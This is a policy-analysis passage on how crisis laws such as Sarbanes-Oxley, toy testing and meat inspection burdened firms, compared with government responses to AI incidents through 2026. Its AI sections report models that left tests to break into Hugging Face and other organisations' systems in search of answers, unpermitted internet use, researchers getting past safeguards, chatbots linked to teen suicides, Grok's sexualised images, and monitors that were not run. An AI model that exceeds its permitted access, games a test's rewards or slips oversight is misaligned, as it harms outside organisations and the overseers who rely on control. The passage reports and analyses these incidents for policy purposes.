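The energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed after accounting scandals that began to emerge in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers companies with publicly traded shares. Its most disputed part, Section 404, concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Managers must assess these controls every year, and an outside auditor must give an opinion on them, called an attestation. This requirement resembles the outside audits that some people want for AI developers, because the auditor examines a company's safeguards as well as its results.

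The costs of Section 404 rise much more slowly than revenue. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, cites a survey in which companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance work. Those with more than $10 billion averaged about $1.8 million.

Some widely quoted figures overstate the Act's cost to small companies. In 2006 Fox News reported an earlier GAO finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had postponed the attestation requirement for companies that small, so much of the gap must come from the fixed cost of any audit, which small companies would have paid without the Act.

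Fee changes in the year a company first needs an attestation are more informative. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, based on 98 companies that lost theirs between 2019 and 2023. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid auditors to help them prepare. GAO warns that its sample may not represent all companies.

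The rule was much more expensive at first. An earlier study cited by GAO found that between 2004 and 2007, fees rose by more than 50% in the year a company became subject to attestation, compared with about 8% at companies already subject to it. In 2007 the body that oversees auditors dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. The burden that companies complain about in the first few years of a law may therefore shrink later, but a small company still has to survive those years.

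#### On either side of the $75 million line

The SEC required companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of $75 million or more to comply first. Companies just above that cutoff are otherwise much like those just below it, so researchers can attribute differences between the two groups to the rule with some confidence.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this comparison and found that compliance made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended. It also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms. This is strong evidence that those firms' shareholders lost from the rule in its early years, when audits were most expensive. The study does not measure any gain to the rest of the market from more trustworthy company accounts.

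A cutoff also gives a company just below it a reason not to grow. Public companies could avoid much of the Act by going private, and Fox News reported a RAND Corporation finding that higher costs had led more small companies to do so. But RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* describes the overall effect on small firms as mixed and does not predict whether the good or bad effects would matter more.

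#### How the exemption grew

| Date | Relief from the auditor's attestation |
|---|---|
| 2004 to 2010 | The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a float below $75 million |
| 2010 | Congress made that exemption permanent |
| 2012 | Congress exempted "emerging growth companies", most of them young, for up to five years (the revenue limit is now $1.235 billion) |
| 2020 | The SEC exempted companies with a float below $700 million and revenue below $100 million |
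| May 2026 | The SEC proposed to exempt every company with a float below $2 billion, and all new listings for five years |

The relief first went to companies that plainly struggled with the cost, but the latest proposal would extend it far beyond them. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, calculated in a letter to the SEC that the proposal would exempt about 1,600 companies from the attestation requirement, 58% of those that now provide one. Under the proposed transition, they would include GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with about 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion, because it has been a separate public company for less than five years. The SEC's chair hopes lower costs will persuade more companies to list their shares, but Georgiev considers the evidence for this mixed at best.

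Auditors also have a financial interest in the outcome. American accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that the proposal puts at risk, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Inspectors who get paid work from a law have a reason to lobby for keeping it, which may be partly why crisis laws are hard to repeal outright. Sarbanes-Oxley has not been repealed, but exemptions have removed much of its coverage.

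The SEC's staff opposed extending the relief to larger companies. Congress asked the staff to study companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million, and Claims Journal (2011) reports that they found no specific evidence that the savings would justify weaker protection for investors.

#### What the audits achieved

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are one way to judge the attestations. According to SEC figures cited by GAO, an average of 1.5% of the largest companies made a material restatement each year from 2014 to 2016, as did 2.7% of mid-sized companies that needed an attestation. Among exempt small companies, the rate was 2.5%, or 4.0% if they were emerging growth companies.

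The similar restatement rates for mid-sized companies and ordinary small ones suggest that attestations made little difference. But an auditor who examines controls may uncover old mistakes, which would raise the rate at companies that need an attestation. Emerging growth companies had the highest rate, perhaps because their accounting systems were new. If so, the young companies that lawmakers exempt from these checks may need them most.

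The audits also missed many problems. A 2023 study cited by GAO looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. It found that auditors had criticised the controls of only 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before, and had approved the rest. An AI baseline that relies on outside auditors could have a similar weakness, especially because auditors know much less about testing AI models than about checking accounts.

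An exemption can also cost a small company money. Several studies reviewed by GAO found that emerging growth companies sold their shares at a larger discount when they first went public, probably because investors knew less about them. The discount compensates investors for the extra risk, and it may offset some of what the company saves on auditors.

### Toy testing after the 2007 recalls

In 2007 and 2008 the CPSC oversaw hundreds of recalls of children's products, some for lead and others for loose magnets that could kill a child who swallowed them. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which Congress passed in 2008, set strict limits on lead and some plastic-softening chemicals, and required makers of products for children aged 12 and under to have them tested at an independent laboratory before sale. Adler (2011), in *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, describes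 the aim as having the CPSC prevent injuries rather than respond after they happen.

Small makers also had to pay for tests, though they had not caused the best-known recalls. A craftswoman who had made children's products at home in Connecticut for 12 years told the Senate, on behalf of the Handmade Toy Alliance, that she had welcomed the law until she read the fine print. She said her products were safe but the tests could put her out of business. A wooden-toy maker with about 1,000 products estimated in 2008 that testing them all would cost $1 million each time.

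#### Mattel's own laboratories

Mattel, the country's largest toy maker, made six of the lead recalls in 2007, covering more than 2 million toys. In 2009 the CPSC let it run the required tests in its own laboratories. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*, the agency accepted that the laboratories were protected from corporate influence. Mattel argued that having testers a few feet from the production line let it test more than any other toy company. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the CPSC later approved two more Mattel laboratories after concluding that they would protect consumers at least as well as outside ones.

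The decision was defensible on safety grounds. Mattel had had no lead recalls since 2007, and any company could apply for the same treatment. But only a firm large enough to run a laboratory could use it, while small competitors had to pay outside laboratories. Reason's *Plastic Politics* reports that Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for the provision when most small toy makers did not know the law was coming. Mattel had done much to provoke the law, yet it got a way to comply that suited it two years before Congress gave small firms relief. A large AI developer could gain a similar advantage if a law accepted tests by its own staff but required start-ups without such staff to hire outsiders.

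Adler thought that most medium and large companies already met or exceeded the new requirements, except the one to use an approved laboratory. If so, they had less to change than firms with no testing programme. AI laws that copy the practices of leading developers would probably favour those developers in the same way.

#### Relief for small makers

Congress amended the law in August 2011, with only two House members voting against, to relax the testing rules for "small batch" manufacturers. These have annual revenue below $1 million and make fewer than 7,500 units of the product. About 2,300 businesses registered as small batch manufacturers in 2019. They must still use outside laboratories to test for some hazards, including those from pacifiers and from small parts that could choke a toddler. The relief therefore depends on the danger as well as the size of the firm, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley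 exemptions depend on company size and time since listing.

The CPSC also reduced costs without lowering the safety standard by letting toy makers rely on tests of components, including their suppliers' tests, instead of testing every finished toy. The wooden toy maker used this change to cut the estimated $1 million to about $50,000, although it still dropped many products that sold in small numbers. Start-ups that build on another company's AI model could save money in the same way if they could rely on the supplier's tests for risks that their own changes did not affect. But the toy maker had trouble persuading an online retailer to accept component tests. The CPSC cannot force retailers to accept them, so meeting a private standard can still cost more than complying with the law, as it did for small farms selling to large salad companies.

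Neither change helped the doll importer much, whose German supplier was too big to count as a small-batch manufacturer. CPSC staff acknowledge that a manufacturer with 300 employees may be small by the government's usual definition but too large for the exemption. The same gap may help explain why mid-sized firms across the economy have high compliance costs.

#### Safer toys and missing toy makers

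American toy recalls fell from 172 in 2008 to 12 in fiscal year 2019. The law probably contributed, since it required tests for lead, which had caused many of the recalls. But 2008 was an unusually bad year, so some decline was likely anyway. Large retailers also demanded their own tests, and the lead limits might have reduced recalls even without mandatory outside testing.

The CPSC staff found no evidence that testing had driven out small companies disproportionately. Small firms made up more than 98% of American doll, toy and game manufacturers in 2017, the same as in 2008. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the share would barely change even if many small firms closed. If 200 of the 980 small firms in an industry of 1,000 closed, small firms would still make up 97.5% of those left. Other figures are more reassuring. The number of businesses with no employees rose, and toy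 imports from Germany grew from $55 million in 2011 to $69 million in 2019. The losses seem to have been concentrated among makers of unusual products. Several crib suppliers told the CPSC that firms making custom cribs had left the market, although the total number of crib suppliers rose slightly.

### Meat inspection after Jack in the Box

In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box infected more than 700 people with *E. coli*, and four children died. A 1996 US Department of Agriculture rule required every federally inspected meat and poultry plant to identify the points where its products could become contaminated, then control and record conditions at each one. Slaughter plants also had to test carcasses for bacteria.

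The department staggered the deadlines by plant size. Plants with at least 500 workers had to comply by January 1998, those with 10 to 499 by January 1999, and the smallest by January 2000. The delay gave the smallest plants time to learn from the large plants' mistakes and to use training materials that did not exist in 1996. The number of carcass tests also rose with output, at one for every 300 cattle in larger plants, so the cost of testing was not fixed. But every plant had to write a safety plan and keep records, regardless of output.

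The planning and paperwork therefore probably cost more per pound at a small plant than at a large one. The number of plants that closed because of the rule is harder to establish, because small slaughterhouses had been disappearing for decades as large packers took over the trade. Many of those that closed after 1998 might have closed anyway.

Infections with the type of *E. coli* that caused the outbreak became less common in the years after the rule took effect. The rule may have caused some of the decline, but meat companies and restaurants were also making changes that it did not require.

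### When relief comes and who gets it

Critics of crisis legislation often describe a sequence in which lawmakers impose a broad rule, small firms complain and an exemption follows. The toy law fits this well. Sarbanes-Oxley also fits, except that the smallest companies never had to obtain the auditor's attestation. They waited six years to learn whether they would have to, while the SEC moved the deadline. The meat rule does not fit, because its allowance for small plants was there from the beginning and later expired. Nor does the produce law described earlier, which exempted small farms when Congress passed it. Legislators can evidently anticipate the problem, and may be doing so more often after the complaints about earlier laws.

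Relief that comes years later does little for a start-up. Congress took three years to help small toy makers and eight to decide how to treat the smallest listed companies. Many start-ups run out of money before then, and a toy maker that had already dropped a product did not necessarily bring it back. Small AI firms would benefit more from staggered deadlines or shared test results from the start than from an exemption several years later.

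The prospect of an exemption also weakens small firms' reason to join a shared baseline. In the worked example of one large firm and ten small ones, the law would have cost each small firm $15 million. If small firms expect legislators to exempt them, their expected cost falls towards zero. They would then gain almost nothing from preventing the law, but would still pay $2 million a year for the baseline. Fear of backlash would give a reason to join only to firms that expected the law to apply to them.

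A harsh law could hurt mid-sized developers the most relative to their size, because they may be too large for an exemption but have much less revenue than OpenAI or Google to pay for compliance. They therefore have a strong interest in preventing such a law, but might still not act alone. With the example's figures, a firm would adopt the baseline by itself only if it expected the law to cost it more than about $163 million.

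## What governments did after AI incidents

The accounting, toy and meat laws bound firms that had done nothing wrong. After the best-known AI incidents up to December 2026, governments usually began with the firm at fault and used powers they already had. Laws that bind every developer were rarer and took longer. But after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the White House started making demands of frontier developers in general, including some with no known part in any incident.

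### A robotaxi company loses its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change the software that made the taxi move after the collision.

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. The department considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because officials had not seen video of a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian. Cruise disputed this at the time. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

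Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its driverless taxis on the same streets, and in March 2024 another California regulator let it expand to Los Angeles. Barnett and King argued that regulators penalise whole industries when they cannot tell good performers from bad ones. California's regulators could tell them apart because each company held its own permits and had to report its crashes. Developers of AI models don't need such permits in the United States, so officials have no way as simple to stop only one developer.

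### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after long conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both families sued, alleging that the chatbots had worsened their sons' distress when they should have directed them to help. OpenAI denied responsibility. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology, agreed to settle with the Setzer family and others in January 2026.

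Crisis-line messages, age limits and parental controls were all feasible before these deaths, and both companies added protections afterwards. It is much harder to know whether such measures would have saved either boy.

California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, nearly 20 months after the first death. The law covers anyone who offers a companion chatbot in the state, with no exemption for small operators. Operators must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. A person harmed by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

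California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is the clearest case of an AI incident leading to a law that applies beyond the company involved. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill about three months after Sewell Setzer's family sued Character.AI over his death. The Federal Trade Commission also looked beyond the companies that families had sued. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven firms, including Meta and Snap.

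Legislators softened SB 243 by dropping a ban on certain reward techniques that keep users talking. On the day the governor signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill that might have kept many companion chatbots away from children. The remaining duties are mostly cheap to meet. A three-person start-up can write a procedure and add a reminder, although the threat of lawsuits could cost it far more.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

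Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The incident seems at least as preventable as any other on this list, because other companies' image tools already refused many such requests and xAI restricted Grok's image editing within weeks of the outcry.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January. The British communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, as did California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. All of these actions targeted X or xAI, and rival chatbots stayed available.

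The scandal also helped advance general rules that were already pending. British ministers said they would bring into force a provision, passed by Parliament in 2025, that makes creating such images an offence. The US Senate passed a bill to let victims sue, as it had in 2024. Like the 1938 drug law, such measures shouldn't be counted entirely as backlash.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent content. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not indicate a credible and imminent threat. The press reported this, and two weeks after the shooting Canada's minister for AI summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. The company promised to refer more cases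 to the police.

The model did not malfunction in any obvious way. OpenAI detected the problem but decided not to report it to the police, a decision that looks terrible in hindsight. A report might have prevented the attack, but nobody can be confident of that, because officers already knew of the attacker and had visited the home before.

A rule requiring such reports would be harder for a small firm to follow than SB 243, because someone has to read alarming conversations and decide which users are dangerous. A start-up may have nobody trained to do that, and if it reported every alarming conversation as a precaution, it would expose many harmless people to police attention.

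### An executive order that came before the accidents

Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American security officials and financial regulators when the company introduced it in April 2026. According to Kahn and Forlini, the officials and regulators worried that models with its hacking ability could be used against banks. They were reacting to potential harm rather than to harm the model had already done.

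President Trump planned to sign an executive order on preventing AI cyber threats on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump's former adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him. He signed a narrower order on 2 June.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

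The threshold depends on what a model can do, so a small developer whose model is exceptionally good at hacking would be covered too. The scheme is voluntary, so that developer could stay out without consequence, at least on paper.

### Export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic, which had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

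On 12 June the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Firms that had begun building products on Fable also lost access.

The Commerce Department had often sent letters of this type to chip exporters, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls applying one to an AI model unprecedented and warns of uncertainty for AI and cloud companies. The government did not publish the order or explain why it had chosen Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that the company was a political target, because the Department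 of War had labelled it a supply chain risk in February.

Anthropic maintains that the failure was minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. Anthropic had also set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin for error, and it believes the researchers did not get past that margin. The company has an interest in defending its product, but it says government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

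Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to such techniques. Within three weeks, though, it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more legitimate programming requests. Anthropic could therefore have closed this particular gap earlier if someone had found it. The strongest binding action against a frontier developer in 2026 thus followed a weakness rather than an accident, since nobody had reported any harm from the gap.

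The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. During that period, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious failures, provide computing power for government research, and work with other companies on a voluntary industry standard.

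Anthropic had also begun drafting a common severity scale for safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each failure on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A failure would score low if only an expert could exploit it, and only for one task that weaker models can already do. Anthropic argues that, without such a scale, governments have no agreed point at which to act.

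Forestalling broad restrictions is a sensible use of a shared baseline. If officials had been able to look up the Amazon finding on an accepted scale, they might have asked for a repair instead of cutting off every foreign user. But the companies started writing the standard after the government had acted.

#### The effect on OpenAI

At about the same time, DW reports, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol widely available on 9 July, after talks about its safeguards. The request looks like spillover, because OpenAI had no part in Fable's failure, but officials might have been nervous about GPT-5.6 anyway, given its hacking ability.

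The administration denied that it was running a licensing system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) disagree in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describing a later Senate bill for compulsory licences as putting the administration's existing approach into law. A developer cannot easily refuse a request from officials who have just shut down a competitor's best model.

### The July intrusions

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, during an internal test of their hacking ability, its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible.

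Automated monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI used monitors to read its models' written reasoning during much of its other work, but had not turned them on for these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation.

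There had also been warnings. In late May, one team saw a model using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not appreciate what that team had seen, and the tests resumed. OpenAI concluded that the incident "should never have occurred".

The company imposed substantial restrictions on itself before any government did. It paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also required monitoring for many tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

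#### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, in one case reaching several hundred rows of live data. The earliest intrusion was in April.

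A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the tests connected to the internet when everyone believed they were sealed off. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely. A much smaller company could afford these ordinary precautions.

When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, the incidents might never have come to light. One company's account of its failure led a competitor to discover its own, which is a benefit of shared incident reports that the economic models of races leave out.

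Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, complain that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for independent verification. The complaint is true of Anthropic but less so of OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already publicly reported that something had attacked it.

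Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams, objects to the usual description of the models in the July incident as "rogue" because they were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them with faulty rewards. If the test design was at fault, stricter testing rules might be enough, but people who see a loss of control tend to want limits on the models themselves.

### Calls for a law and measures that took effect

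Members of Congress reacted within days. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, that a new bill would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for compulsory independent testing and disclosure of incidents. His office then issued a letter demanding hearings and federal safeguards.

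Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation of OpenAI through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* adds that Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called its decision to continue testing reckless.

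OpenAI let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but this did not satisfy its critics in Congress. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter on 9 September in which he cited a newspaper report that the company had given the groups data from only one week of the episode. Representative Casar found the company's answers insufficient, and his office complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted.

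None of this produced a federal law in 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of progress to disagreement in Congress and the president's opposition to regulation. In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

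The July incident may still lead to a law. Congress passed the 1938 drug law about eight months after the elixir deaths, and it created new duties for chemical plants two years after Bhopal. Democrats, who have stressed the need to regulate AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), won control of Congress in November 2026.

#### Demands from the White House

The executive branch moved faster, though it avoided the word "regulation". On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

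Trump then announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he had met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies the week before. By mid-October the task force was telling laboratories to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the line "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

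After a summer of accidents, the government asked every frontier developer for incident reports and outside audits, two of the four usual parts of a shared safety baseline. The developers could have agreed on these practices among themselves. The demands were much lighter than those in the bills before Congress, and they did not single out OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer with a clean record had to find an auditor by the same date as the others.

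The July intrusion was probably not the only cause. Reports of further intrusions appeared in September, several researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic gave public warnings, and an election was approaching. Small developers seem to have been unaffected, since the deadline applied to frontier developers.

According to CyberScoop, five Democratic senators wrote in a letter that the administration had been too passive towards OpenAI after a real intrusion and too heavy-handed towards Anthropic. They warned that unpredictable interventions could push customers to Chinese models.

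### Lawsuits from opposite directions

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The groups asked a San Francisco court to stop all five companies from developing or releasing new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems.

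Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face intrusion, then describes an intrusion into an Australian government health database, an attempt to break into a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to vote data in Georgia. All of these incidents involved OpenAI or Anthropic models. The opening pages support the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX with public statements by the companies or their leaders about the dangers of AI.

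If the court granted the request, three companies would have to stop largely because of what two others had done and what all five had admitted about the technology, which would be a severe form of spillover. But the groups would first have to persuade a judge to halt an industry that Congress has declined to regulate.

The complaint also uses the companies' candour about risk against them, quoting Anthropic's share offering documents, in which the company warns that a catastrophe could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Securities law gives a company good reason to disclose such a risk, but companies that are not selling shares might conclude from the lawsuit that they should write less about the dangers of their products.

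Two months earlier, a different lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs say the alleged agreement broke antitrust law and may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Within four months of the July disclosures, the same companies faced claims both for holding back together and for not stopping. Whatever the court decides, Felstead's warning that antitrust law might discourage cooperation on safety no longer looks hypothetical.

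### The cases compared

| Case and firm | What failed | Would a known precaution have helped? | Government response and speed | Who bore the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi accident, 2023 (Cruise) | Car dragged a pedestrian, and the firm gave an incomplete account | Yes | Permits suspended after 22 days | Cruise only |
| Teenagers' deaths, 2024 and 2025 (Character.AI, OpenAI) | Chatbots allegedly worsened users' distress | Possibly | California law about 20 months after the first death | Every operator in the state |
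| Sexualised images, 2026 (xAI) | Grok altered photographs of real people | Yes | Blocks and investigations within weeks | Mainly xAI and X |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 (OpenAI) | Firm did not report a banned user to police | Unclear | Minister summoned the firm after two weeks | OpenAI |
| Fable 5 safeguards, June 2026 (Anthropic) | Researchers got past some safeguards | Partly | Export controls three days after release | Anthropic, with a request to OpenAI |
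| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 (OpenAI) | Models left a test and entered another firm's systems | Very probably | Bill within two days, White House demands within three months | OpenAI first, then frontier developers generally |
| Three intrusions, disclosed July 2026 (Anthropic) | Tests were connected to the internet by mistake | Yes | Part of the same wider response | Frontier developers generally |

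The severity of the response had little to do with the amount of harm. Anthropic lost the use of two models over a weakness that had caused no reported harm. OpenAI's models broke into another company, and the government's direct response was mostly questions. The tools available to officials seem to explain the difference better. Officials can apply a permit, an export licence or a website block to one company in days, while a statute takes months or years and usually covers everyone.

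In the worked example of one large firm and ten small ones, if only half of the years with an incident led to a costly law for all, even the large firm no longer gained by adopting the baseline on its own. Among these cases, only the teenagers' deaths have clearly led to a new law for every firm, so fear of such a law may be a weak motive for taking precautions. The losses a firm suffers from its own accident seem to be a stronger one. Cruise lost its business, Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days and OpenAI delayed its research. A large developer therefore has strong reasons to take precautions even if it cares nothing about the industry's shared reputation.

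However, seven famous cases cannot give a reliable estimate of the odds. They are famous partly because governments reacted to them, and three were less than six months old in December 2026.

### Whether a safety framework spared anyone

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all published safety frameworks before their incidents, but all three still drew official attention. Anthropic received the harshest order, even though it had doubled the number of staff working on Fable's safeguards in the month before release and had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

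The frameworks also failed to prevent the incidents, for different reasons. xAI's policy dealt mainly with catastrophes such as biological attacks, so it did little about sexualised images. OpenAI had good monitors but did not run them on the tests that needed them most. It planned a review under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, after it finished investigating the intrusion. Anthropic believed that its test environments were sealed and did not check. A baseline that required a written framework would have changed nothing in these three cases, but one that required live monitoring of dangerous tests and proof that they were isolated might have stopped most of the July intrusions.

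A framework may still have made the government response less severe. Anthropic already had the staff and government contacts to build a new filter and have officials test it within three weeks, which probably helped end the export controls. A start-up in the same position could have been shut out of the market for much longer. But none of these cases involved a frontier developer without a framework, so they don't show how much worse such a company would have fared.

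The worst known AI incidents of 2026 came from large firms, contrary to the usual story in which a careless small developer causes trouble for the rest of the industry. This doesn't mean small developers are safer. Large firms have the most capable models and run the most dangerous tests on them. They also have the resources to search 141,006 records for signs of trouble. If a small developer's model had entered other organisations' systems, neither the developer nor those organisations might know.

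That difference may not last. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar hacking ability soon. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed after the intrusion, thinks governments are more likely to restrict open models with advanced hacking skills than to encourage them. Small developers and groups that publish open models would then face restrictions because of a failure at OpenAI. Defenders could also lose access to open models they use. Hugging Face responded to the attack with an open Chinese model because the leading American models kept refusing its requests for help.

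## Which safety commitments AI developers have adopted, and how competition shaped them

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all made public safety commitments before their incidents, as had most other leading Western developers. The argument for a shared baseline depends on enough firms adopting it, and getting leading developers to sign has not been the main difficulty. But some of the most important promises depend on what rivals do, outsiders had little access to check them before the autumn of 2026, and few small developers have promised anything.

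### Who signed

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, the first large set of such promises. These included having people try to make their models misbehave before release, protecting model weights, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Stability AI, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

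At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents promised to publish a safety framework by the following February. Each framework was to define the level of severe risk the company would not accept and explain how the company would stay below it. Four more companies joined later. By METR's count in December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. IBM, Mistral and Samsung were among those that had not.

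The European Union's Code of Practice had 26 signatories within weeks of its publication in July 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of demands that went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer signed, although 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had accepted a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry association in December 2024.

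The table adds two agreements from the autumn of 2026, which came after the July intrusions.

| Commitment | Date | Who signed | Some who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 2023 to 2024 | 16 companies | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Apple, DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | 26 companies, and xAI in part | Meta, Chinese developers |
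| White House Accord | September 2026 | 6 companies | Microsoft, Amazon, all small developers |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 countries | Google, Meta, the United States, China |

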